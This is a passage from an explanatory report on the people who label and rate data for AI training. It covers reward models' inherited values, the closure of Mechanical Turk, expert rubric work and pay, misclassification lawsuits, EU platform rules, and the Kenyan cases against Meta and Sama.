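Tuning took both models further from both Nigerian and American English. The last column still changes as the theory predicts, rising by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and falling by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1, but Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English only in relative terms, because it moved even further from American English.

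The clearest difference in style was in contractions. After tuning, Llama 2 tended to write "it is" where Llama 3.1 wrote "it's". Chooi connects this with the formal English that Nigerian schools teach. Another possible explanation is that Meta might have asked for a friendlier tone in the later model or used different example answers. The Nigerian and American texts also cover different subjects, which could affect the distances. It is likely but not certain that Meta used Scale's Nigerian workers for Llama 2.

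If anything, the counts for "delve" point the other way. The tuned Llama 3.1, released after the lockout, used it more often than the tuned Llama 2, with 12 word pairs against 7 in outputs of similar length. Chooi considers these numbers too small to be conclusive. Comparing Kenyan and Philippine English might be a better test, because the lockout affected Kenyan workers but not Filipino ones. If workers' English matters, Llama should have moved away from Kenyan English but not from Philippine English.

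### Values a model has before anyone rates it

A reward model is usually a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text before it is trained on workers' labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the values a reward model starts with survive training on preference labels.

Researchers used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama favoured versions of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both models on the same preference data, so the raters couldn't have caused the difference.

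The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The language models they were built on already differed in the same way.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical labels. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. By that standard, NVIDIA's 40,000 or so would leave much of a model's starting values in place. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, although its training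 method deliberately preserved more of the original model.

These were mostly one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues trained only small models. They also adjusted only a limited set of added weights, a common way to save money that may leave more of the original model intact. But the differences between the Llama and Gemma base models also appeared in much larger versions, and tended to grow with size. Christian and colleagues also cite Murthy and colleagues, who found that the choice of starting model had a lasting effect on how chatbots trade one value against another.

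Raters may still matter. The gap narrowed because training on the labels moved both models towards the same preferences, and labels from different raters might have moved them towards other preferences. Christian and colleagues varied the starting model and the data but not the raters' backgrounds, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Ali and colleagues. They do show that a model's values can't be assumed to match those of its raters, because two models trained on the same raters' labels can have different values.

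### How much the workers' identity can explain

Nobody yet knows how much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from its workers' backgrounds, and the amount surely varies with the question. Backgrounds probably matter little when a worker checks whether a program runs, and most when groups disagree strongly, the candidate answers reflect that disagreement, and the instructions leave the choice to the worker. Whether a developer should want backgrounds to matter depends on which of Coyne's three roles it has given the workers.

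A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to workers in, say, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States, with the same instructions, pay and deadlines. Researchers would train a separate copy of the same model on each country's labels, and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance. None of the experiments so far has done this with the workers who do most of the labelling.

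On current evidence, workers' identity is a reasonable explanation for small differences in what a model treats as offensive or caring. It is a weak explanation for a chatbot's politics, because the starting model and the developer's instructions are at least as likely to be responsible. The claim that workers' backgrounds explain why chatbots use the word "delve" so often rests on a handful of word counts.

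## Whether the work is disappearing or moving to experts

Workers' backgrounds will affect future chatbots only if developers keep paying people for their judgments. One forecast is that AI feedback, in which a model does the rating instead of a person, will replace most raters. A rival forecast is that developers will still need people, but for harder judgments, so lawyers and doctors will replace general crowd workers. Pathless Path's *Will you train the models for pay?* quotes Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, as saying he wouldn't be surprised if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years.

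Both forecasts could be partly right, since deciding whether a comment is rude is a very different job from judging a legal brief. Developers could also buy fewer hours of human work in total but pay much more for each hour.

### What AI feedback replaces

To collect AI feedback, a developer gives a model a prompt, two answers and a written principle, such as preferring the answer less likely to help a criminal. The model picks an answer, and the developer uses that choice as they would a worker's preference label. In 2022, Anthropic published an early version of this method called Constitutional AI, in which a model judged harmlessness while people still judged helpfulness. People also write the principles and rubrics and check samples of the model's choices, and the rating model has usually learned from earlier human labels.

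*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that early studies often found models more effective than individual crowd workers at simple labelling. It tests a way to get more out of a few experts. Several models label the same material, and experts concentrate on the cases where the models disagree. The models then use the experts' comments to revise the codebook, the written rules for labelling. The revised codebook worked better than one that experts had written by hand. If the models agreed on 9,000 of 10,000 items, experts would need to read at most 1,000, but they would miss any mistake that all the models made.

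That study concerns labelling, but when the task is judging preferences, a model's consistency can be a drawback. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that AI raters could prevent mistakes caused by tiredness or inattention, but also reports researchers' concern that these raters could replace human perspectives. If a model always predicts the popular choice, its feedback leaves out the minority labels that would have limited the reward gap between two answers. AI feedback is therefore a better substitute for human feedback where careful people would agree than where a developer wants to know how people's opinions differ.

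### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). In late August, a banner on the site announced that it would close for good on 30 September. Amazon's only explanation was that the decision followed "an assessment".

Others have offered their own explanations. In The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), Krista Pawloski, a worker who organises with the advocacy group Turkopticon, said Mechanical Turk had been declining for years. She said Amazon had put fewer resources into improving it and many workers had moved to competing platforms. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) points out that AI systems were taking over some simple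 tasks.

If Pawloski is right, much of the work continues elsewhere, though tasks that models have taken over are probably gone for good. She said some insurance and travel companies still relied on the site and were scrambling to replace it, so at least some demand for simple human work remained. But Amazon hasn't published how many workers or tasks the site had in its last years, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the decline came from AI.

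Workers had about five weeks to prepare. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only a fraction of them saw the banner and that most of those she met heard the news from one another. She had turned to the site in 2015, when illness forced her to work from home, and it became her full-time job.

According to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), buyers had until 30 October to accept or reject completed tasks, after which Amazon approved the rest automatically. Workers originally had until the same date to confirm how they wanted to be paid. Amazon later extended the workers' deadline to 30 November, but the notice of the change is dated 12 November, almost two weeks after the first deadline.

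### Why developers pay for rubrics

While simple tasks have become cheaper to automate, developers have been spending heavily on professional judgment. The journalist Josh Dzieza explained the change in a March 2026 investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, excerpted at length in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Training on people's ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works, which lets a model learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed rubrics that could serve as tests.

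A rubric can be cheap for the developer despite the expert's high hourly rate, because a model can apply it many times. Suppose a doctor charges $150 an hour and takes two hours to write a rubric. During training, the chatbot writes 1,000 answers and a second model scores them all. The doctor's work costs 30 cents per answer, plus the cost of running the models. If general raters on $15 an hour spent ten minutes on each answer instead, the developer would pay them $2.50 per answer. With the doctor, the developer pays ten times as much per hour but needs only two hours of human work instead of about 167. It would have to order about 83 such rubrics to buy as many hours from doctors as it would have bought from general raters.

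*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well models handle office documents, used rubrics from a pool of 49 experts in 12 industries. Experts on the project averaged about ten years of professional experience. Vendors chose them through skills tests, interviews with a recruiter or an AI system, and checks on their previous employers.

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that better models make this expertise scarcer. A test question can't show which leading model is best if they all answer it correctly or all get it wrong. The useful questions lie close to the limit of what models can do, and fewer people can write them as that limit rises. Hiring thousands of less expert people wouldn't help, because they would mostly write questions that are too easy. But the argument applies less to subjects where software can check the answers, since a mathematician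 doesn't need to grade a proof that a computer can verify.

### What experts earn

Advertised rates for experts are far above what general data workers receive. *Human Labor Behind AI* (2026) examined 223 job listings on Mercor on 7 December 2025 and found an average of $74 an hour. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Rates on Mercor also differed by region, so experts with similar skills may earn different amounts.

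The average worker may earn far less than $74 if the lowest-paid listings hire the most people, much as the lowest-paying buyers on Mechanical Turk posted far more of the work. Listings also don't show how many hours of work people get or how much unpaid time they spend on interviews and training.

Esposito and Zhang had better earnings data, from the vendor micro1, on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these professionals earned 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50 per cent for those with the hardest tasks and scarcest qualifications, and close to zero for routine tasks. This fits the forecast that demand is moving towards harder judgments.

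Comparing hourly pay can still make contract work look better paid than it is. A lawyer might earn $60 an hour in a salaried job and $72 on the platform, but if her employer also pays for a pension and health insurance worth $15 an hour, she earns less on the platform. The data also come from one vendor and cover people who already had contracts with it, so they provide little information about applicants who waited for work that never came.

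### An expert's working conditions

Some experts have good jobs and do data work in the evenings, but many have recently lost a job or can't find one. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees. Dzieza followed a woman called Katya, who had moved from journalism into content marketing and found that AI had automated much of the work. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more.

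According to The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, an AI interviewer named Melvin then questioned her, and Mercor hired her on condition that she install monitoring software. She wrote prompts for a chatbot, ideal answers to them and criteria for judging other answers. Hundreds of people worked on the same project, and a task took several hours. She enjoyed the work, though nobody told her whose AI system she was training.

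Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) describes other workers who had trouble planning their days. When a vendor announced new tasks at seven in the evening, one worker asked how long the tasks would last, and another wrote, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not." Nobody answered, so the workers exchanged tips on staying awake.

| | Crowd worker on Mechanical Turk | Professional working through a vendor |
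|---|---|---|
| Pay | A median of about $2 an hour in a 2018 study | An average of $74 an hour in Mercor's listings |
| Notice | Tasks could appear at any time and went to whoever took them first | Tasks could start the same evening, and a project could end without warning |
| Monitoring | Approval ratings, and keystroke records for some buyers | Monitoring software on Katya's project |
| Knowledge of the client | The buyer's account name, but often not the purpose | Neither the client nor the purpose, in Katya's case |

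The right-hand column combines several projects, and conditions differ between vendors. But higher pay hasn't brought the security of an ordinary professional job. When Mercor ended its Musen project and offered the workers similar work at a lower rate, they had no more protection than a crowd worker whose tasks had run out. Experts may also know less about who is buying their work than Mechanical Turk workers did. Those workers could at least see the name on a buyer's account and warn one another about it.

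In interviews, academics and professionals who do expert work variously described it as consulting, service, moonlighting or exploitation. Some thought they were helping to outsource their field's judgment and might weaken it. Others hoped to influence the technology from inside. High pay, prestige and a chance to see how AI companies work attracted people in both groups, so taking part is poor evidence that they approve of where the work leads.

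### "Cheap" expertise

Vendors describe this future to clients and investors as an opportunity. *Cheap Expertise*, by Robert Wolfe of Rutgers University and Aayushi Dangol of the research organisation foundry10, covers how vendors' chief executives talk about it and compares how they describe the expertise of AI systems, people and institutions. The study draws on posts on X by five vendors and their chief executives, and on transcripts of 29 podcasts on which the executives appeared between June and December 2025 (Rutgers, 2026).

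Wolfe and Dangol use "cheap" to mean expertise that AI can reproduce at low cost, not experts who work for low pay. Dangol said the future the vendors propose for experts looked precarious, and more like the experience of lower-wage gig workers. Wolfe worries about what would happen to the promise that years of study lead to a comfortable life. Podcast interviews are partly advertising, so the study is better evidence of what vendors promise their clients than of what AI will be able to do.

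Vendors also have to make different claims to developers and experts. Developers will pay more if they believe that a model can absorb an expert's skill, while experts will be keener to join if they believe that people will always be needed. Both claims can be true under Foody's forecast, which assumes that experts will always have more work to teach models.

*Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* quotes him as saying that developers hire individuals because many large firms "don't love the idea" of models that automate their business and so refuse to share their data. Those firms' former employees can sell what they remember. A laid-off banker may have little left to lose by helping to automate banking, whereas a bank that did so would bear much of the resulting loss itself.

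### Training a possible replacement

Katie Williams, a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor, told the Wall Street Journal that she joked with friends about "training AI to take my job someday". Futurism (2026) quotes the remark in an article on unemployed people who teach AI. Doing this work may still be sensible for her, even if AI does eventually take her job.

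Suppose a developer needs 500 of a country's 10,000 translators to train a model and pays each of them $2,000. The model then costs every translator in the country $5,000 in lost work. The 500 each end up $3,000 worse off, the other 9,500 each lose the full $5,000, and the combined loss is $49 million. A translator who turns down the offer still loses the $5,000, because the developer hires someone else, and she also goes without the $2,000.

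Stopping the project would take more than 9,500 refusals, since the developer needs only 500 people to say yes. The offer is also more attractive to someone who has already lost her job to AI, as Katya had reason to believe she had. The example leaves out the customers, who get cheaper translations. It shows only that a worker's accepting the offer doesn't mean her profession will be better off.

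*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) describes a similar problem among employers. Each firm saves money by replacing junior staff with AI, but together they stop training the senior people they will later need to check the AI's work. If that happens on a large scale, vendors could eventually run short of experienced professionals to write rubrics.

Experts can also train a replacement without doing any data work. A professional who corrects an AI system's output at work leaves a record that developers can use as training data, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the "Codifier's Curse". Refusing a contract from Mercor would then do even less to protect her job, because her colleagues might be producing similar data in their ordinary work.

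*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells AI-generated content alongside the work of the people who supplied its training data. Paying those creators can speed up their displacement because it changes the prices the platform sets, but they can still end up better off than without payment because they keep earning as suppliers of data. A translator who receives a single payment for a few hours' work has no such continuing income, so this result would apply to her only if her contract also gave her a share of later earnings.

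*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a whole economy in which ordinary production generates the data that later automates it. Firms ignore how their own production adds to the stock of data that everyone uses. In the version where AI eventually takes over nearly all tasks, wages rise at first and then stagnate. But the takeover slows towards the end, because people remain cheaper for some tasks even after machines can do them. Labour's share of tasks falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to the number of years elapsed, it halves between years 10 and 20 but takes until year 40 to halve again.

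The slow ending is a poor guide to how soon a particular profession will lose work. Data from one task can speed up the automation of related tasks, and Farboodi and colleagues find that a few closely connected sectors can automate quickly while the rest of the economy lags. An accountant could therefore lose work partly because of data from auditors.

### How long demand for one skill lasts

Even a growing vendor may stop needing a particular kind of expert, because each batch of data usually improves a model less than the last. Suppose that a batch of 1,000 graded answers about tax costs $50,000, and that a developer values each percentage point of accuracy at $10,000. The first batch raises the model's accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, which is worth $200,000. The second raises it to 86 per cent, which is worth $60,000. A third would add only two points, worth $20,000, so the developer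 stops paying tax experts even though the model is wrong 14 per cent of the time.

In *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) build these diminishing returns into a theory of why demand for human data will nevertheless continue. Ali Ansari runs micro1, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In the theory, once models have largely learned a skill, developers move workers to new ones. Developers also need people to keep models up to date, because tax laws change, companies rewrite their policies and users ask for new things.

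The basic model assumes that a fixed share of AI's usefulness, δ, wears off each year unless people restore it. In the long run, the share of all labour that goes into human data work is

s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

Here γ is the percentage rise in output from a 1 per cent rise in AI capability, 1 − α measures how much output depends on ordinary labour, and r is the annual discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit is worth than a present one. With γ at 0.06, α at 0.35 and r at 0.05, the share is 6.9 per cent if AI loses a fifth of its usefulness each year, but only 1.5 per cent if it loses a hundredth. The share stays above zero as long as AI loses some of its usefulness each year.

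Ansari and colleagues' own estimate is 5 to 7 per cent of all labour. In the United States, with roughly 160 million workers, 5 per cent would be eight million people, or 40 times the 200,000 who Oxford Economics estimated had earned something from data annotation in 2024. Their definition is broader, since it includes auditing and handling exceptions. Ordinary employees could do that work as part of other jobs, so even a correct estimate wouldn't mean eight million contracts with vendors.

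The conclusion that demand never ends also depends heavily on the model's assumption that only human work can restore AI's usefulness. Under that assumption, the economy's output would eventually fall towards zero without data workers, so some demand for them must remain. If AI feedback could do the same maintenance more cheaply, the formula would no longer hold. The theory gives a good reason to expect some work to continue in fields that change quickly, but it can't show that people rather than models will do it.

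### Vendors' revenue and the number of workers

Vendors' income is growing so far. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, or about $1.2 billion a year, up from an annual rate of more than $450 million in September 2025. Investors had valued Mercor at $10 billion by then or soon after, and Surge AI at $25 billion in the same year, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). These valuations show that investors expected growth to continue, but most of Mercor's income comes from a few developers who could change their methods.

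Worker numbers are harder to compare. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, but that total may include many who rarely work. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific.

Mercor's figures suggest that few of its workers get full-time hours at expert rates. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $23.6 million a week, or $787 for each of its 30,000 workers. Even if Mercor paid all of it to them, that would cover fewer than 11 hours a week at the $74 average in its listings. Either most people work short hours, or many earn much less than $74. Mercor's records of paid hours and rates for each kind of work would show which is true, and whether the growth in expert work makes up for the simpler work that models now do.

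## What law and organising have changed

Vendors usually hire both the lawyer who writes rubrics and the student who compares chatbot answers as independent contractors. In California, employees have a right to the minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of work expenses, but contractors do not. Much of the legal fight over data work is therefore about whether a worker is an employee or a contractor.

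### Employee or contractor

Suppose a Californian spends 30 paid hours a week on a vendor's platform at $25 an hour and eight more on unpaid training. She earns $750, an average of $19.74 an hour over all 38 hours, which is above the state's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50. But California doesn't let an employer use well-paid hours to make up for unpaid ones, so the vendor owes her at least another $132 for the training if she is an employee, and nothing more if she is a contractor.

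California uses the ABC test to decide whether a worker is an employee. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, explains the test in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control how she works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that she runs an independent business of the same kind. A vendor that sells labelled data will struggle to prove that labelling is outside its usual business, even if the worker is a tax lawyer whose own practice might easily satisfy the third condition.

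Steve McKinney, a former worker on Outlier, sued Scale AI on these grounds in December 2024. He alleged that Scale had promised $25 to $40 an hour and then cut or refused pay when a task ran past its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale denied the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court has given the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. If 20,000 people shared the settlement equally, each would get $625 before lawyers' fees.

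Because the parties settled, the court didn't decide whether these workers were employees, and King & Siegel's description of the deal mentions no obligation for Scale to treat future workers as employees. In San Francisco's case against WorkWhile, a gig-staffing company outside data work, the company paid only $1 million, but the judgment requires it to treat its present and future California workers, apart from drivers, as employees, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Chiu secures $1 million settlement for workers misclassified by WorkWhile*. A judgment like that would do more for someone who joins Outlier next year than a fund for past work.

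The firm that sued Scale brought a similar case against Surge AI in May 2025, with claims that include unpaid training (Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes both cases). Mercor was sued a year later in a federal court in Texas. The suit alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*).

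*AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that Mercor asked the judge in June 2026 to send that dispute to arbitration. In arbitration, a private decision-maker hears the case instead of a court, and workers usually have to bring their claims one at a time. If 30,000 workers have each lost $600, their combined claim is worth $18 million, enough to attract a good law firm, but few lawyers would take a single $600 claim. An arbitration clause can therefore protect a vendor even when the workers are right about their employment status.

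Government enforcement would avoid this problem, since an agency can act for all workers at once. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that the US Department of Labor had been investigating Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and Upwork since at least August 2024, but dropped the case on 9 May 2025. On the same day, Chloe Agape sued Scale and HireArt. She had been a contractor, then an hourly employee, then a salaried one, and said she had done similar work throughout. She alleged that even as an employee she got no proper breaks and wasn't paid for some meetings and calls. Scale called claims of this kind inaccurate. If Agape is right, employee status doesn't help workers much unless somebody enforces the rights that come with it.

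Employee status could also take away some of the flexibility workers value. A vendor that has to pay for training and waiting time has a reason to train fewer people and give each of them more work, even though the law doesn't require employers to fix people's hours. A parent who wants five hours a week could lose her place to someone who wants 30.

### The European directive

The European Union chose to write rules for platforms in general. According to *Data Laws at Work* (2025), it has positioned itself as the leader in digital rights for platform workers. The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

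Under the directive, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. This is weaker than California's presumption, which doesn't require the worker to show any control first. Each country also applies its own definition of control, so two people doing the same tasks for Outlier in different countries could have a different employment status.

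Other rules limit automated management, and most of these protect self-employed people too. A platform may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about her while she isn't working. It must tell her which automated systems affect her. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. Suspensions were common in the American union's survey.

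The directive applies according to where the work is done, regardless of where the platform has its headquarters. An American vendor that organises work with automated systems has to follow the rules for its workers in Lisbon, even if they work entirely online. The directive does not protect the vendor's workers in Nairobi, even when the buyer is in Paris.

It is too early to see any effect on pay. For people who were already working on a platform, the presumption applies only from 2 December 2026, so they can't use it to recover wages for earlier years. Workers also depend largely on their own country's version of the rules, so those in countries that adopt theirs late will have to wait.

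The International Labour Organization has been working on standards for platform work that would have a wider reach. In June 2025, its annual conference decided that these should include a binding convention, and left the final text for June 2026. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so Kenyan or Philippine data workers could use its rights in court only after their own governments had acted.

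### The privacy complaints about Outlier

Europeans who work on Outlier can already use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints about the platform in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, sets out the allegations:

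- Outlier's pages send data about workers to outside companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. Researchers counted up to 19 trackers and said some of the records could be turned into a replay of a work session.
- Workers have to prove their identity repeatedly, with images of official documents and video of their faces.
- Four workers asked for a copy of their data and got no answer.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. It also said that the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and make payments accurate, and it denied selling workers' data or using it to train customers' models. Regulators haven't ruled on any of the complaints.

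Under Scale's published terms, workers have little choice about being monitored. On some projects, Scale's software captures the worker's screen about once a minute, and the images can include other tabs and private notifications. Workers may refuse, but then they can't do paid work on that project. In public, Scale stresses that workers consent to monitoring, but its monitoring notice relies on a different legal ground, "legitimate interests", which requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights. Under the notice, automated detections can also lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Under the new directive, a person would have to decide whether to suspend a worker.

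A win for noyb wouldn't directly raise anyone's hourly rate. But the right to a copy of one's data could help in a pay dispute, because a worker could use a record of logins and task times to calculate her effective hourly wage. Stored records also put workers at risk. In April 2026, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over a data breach that allegedly exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.

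### Kenya's cases against Meta and Sama

Outlier's workers know which company to complain about, but in Kenya, employees of an outsourcing firm have spent years trying to establish that its client is also responsible for their treatment. The main cases were brought by content moderators rather than people who train chatbots, but a ruling on who is responsible would matter to anyone who works for a vendor.

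Nothias, a researcher at New York University, recounts that Daniel Motaung, a former moderator at Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, union-busting and poor mental health support. The dispute over jurisdiction took up most of the case's first two years. Meta argued that a Kenyan court couldn't hear a case against companies incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023, a judge kept Meta in the case, after Motaung's lawyers had pointed out that it earns advertising revenue in Kenya.

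By then Meta had decided to close the Nairobi moderation centre that Sama ran, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. A judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they had used its software to do the work. In June, the court issued interim orders that Sama keep paying the moderators and that the moderators receive medical and psychological care.

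Mediation that autumn failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to go to trial, but the Associated Press (2026) reported that the moderators' case was still open in April 2026. After four years, the workers had won the right to sue Meta in Kenya and some temporary protection, but they had no final judgment on compensation.

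Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023 but kept labelling data for Meta. On 16 April 2026, it announced that 1,108 people in Nairobi would lose their jobs because Meta had ended a major contract. Sama had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). It planned to keep annotating data for other clients (TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*), but seven months later it told its creditors that it was closing and selling its assets. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama blamed the lawsuits.

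### Did the lawsuits destroy the jobs?

One reading of Sama's end is that enforcing labour law drives work away. Foreign companies could see that Kenyan judges were willing to keep a client in court for years, which gave them a reason to send work elsewhere. HapaKenya (2026) suggests that the timing of Meta's exit points to legal and regulatory pressure. Sama had just over 3,000 workers in Kenya in 2025, and the April cuts removed roughly a third of them. The loss was serious because, as the earlier trial in Nairobi found, referrals to jobs at Sama had raised poor applicants' earnings considerably.

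But the lawsuits don't explain the timing of Meta's departure very well. They had been running for almost four years when Meta left, and it had kept buying data work from Sama for most of that time. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports another explanation from workers on the contract. In February 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet revealed that Meta's smart glasses were capturing intimate footage. One worker said that the task queues were empty by midnight that day, and that managers began looking for whoever had leaked the information. Her account of Meta's motives is second-hand. Sama's own explanation also needs caution, since a failing company has reasons to blame its opponents in court rather than its dependence on one client.

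On the other reading, Sama was a weak intermediary that bore risks its client had created. Suppose a vendor bills a client $20 million a year and makes $1 million in profit. Counselling and shorter shifts would prevent most psychological harm but would cost $2 million a year, so the vendor doesn't provide them. Some years later, a court awards the workers $15 million. The vendor can't pay and closes. The workers recover only part of what they are owed, and the client has had years of cheap labels. If the client had been liable too, it would have had good reason to pay $22 million a year from the start.

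Both readings can be partly right, because lawsuits may put a vendor out of business when it is easier to sue than its client. The two readings lead to opposite policies, however. Fairwork (2025) describes a draft Kenyan law, the Business Law (Amendment) Bill 2024, that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human-rights violations. Thirty-five workers are challenging it in court. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants tighter regulation of outsourcing and compensation for the workers. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the group's argument that workers are left to pursue a contractor while the client benefits. Sama's liquidation strengthens that argument, because a judgment against Sama alone may now be worth very little.

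The second reading seems more convincing about who should pay. There is little evidence on whether enforcement led to job losses. Sama's accounts could show whether legal costs or the loss of Meta's business did more damage, and Meta's later contracts could show whether it moved the same tasks to a country with weaker courts.

### What workers' organisations have won

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed what became the African Content Moderators Union, with help from Kenya's Communications Workers' Union. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also records the moderators' claim that Meta and Sama ended the earlier contract to punish them for organising. The union has helped map the supply chain, and its members' cases have established that Meta can face trial in Kenya. It hasn't had the chance to negotiate pay with Sama. When Fairwork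 assessed Sama in 2025, the firm's written policy allowed staff to join unions, but it had not recognised an independent body or taken steps towards a collective agreement. One employee said managers responded to requests for better pay or shorter hours by saying, "You have a choice; you can quit."

The Data Labelers Association, also in Kenya, represents data annotators. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told Arends that direct employment by Meta would bring good pay and protection from harm. Meta, as the buyer, would have to agree to this, because a vendor can't grant it.

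Crowd workers have an even harder time, because they have no shared employer to bargain with. Turkopticon, which Mechanical Turk workers ran, helped people deal with wrongful suspensions and mass rejections of finished work. Kauffman, its lead organiser, recalls that organisers met Amazon's staff to pass on complaints and suggest solutions. She credits a handful of institutions with adopting fair-pay guidelines, but doesn't report that Amazon changed its terms. Although Turkopticon could help workers avoid bad buyers, it had no power to make Amazon negotiate, even over the site's closure.

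### Voluntary standards

The best documented improvements in pay and terms at an outsourcing firm came from a voluntary scheme. Sama invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023 and at first scored zero out of ten. After Sama made or promised 24 changes, its score rose to five. Fairwork completed a second assessment in October 2025.

| Subject | What Sama had changed by October 2025 | What workers still lacked |
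|---|---|---|
| Pay | Raised its minimum in Kenya from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings a month | A living wage that covers food for dependants |
| Hours | Counted compulsory meetings and wellness sessions as paid time | Confidence that they could refuse unpaid overtime |
| Contracts | Matched the length of contracts to projects | Permanent jobs, or any pay while waiting for a new contract |
| Monitoring | Stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software | Freedom from close supervision, which some said extended to toilet visits |
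| Complaints | Promised to keep grievances out of decisions on renewal | Evidence that the promise worked |

The Kenyan pay rise was only 2.3 per cent, and the minimum in Kampala rose by 4.7 per cent. Paying for meetings may have been worth more. If managers followed the policy, someone who spent three hours a week in compulsory meetings on top of a 45-hour week would be paid for more than 6 per cent more time.

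Sama's score nevertheless fell to three. Fairwork couldn't confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 promises, and this time it gave points only for changes that had happened. The lower score therefore doesn't show that conditions got worse. The evidence is also limited, because Sama refused to give Fairwork access to its sites or allow a company-wide survey. Fairwork instead interviewed 32 workers, some of whom it found through unions and worker groups.

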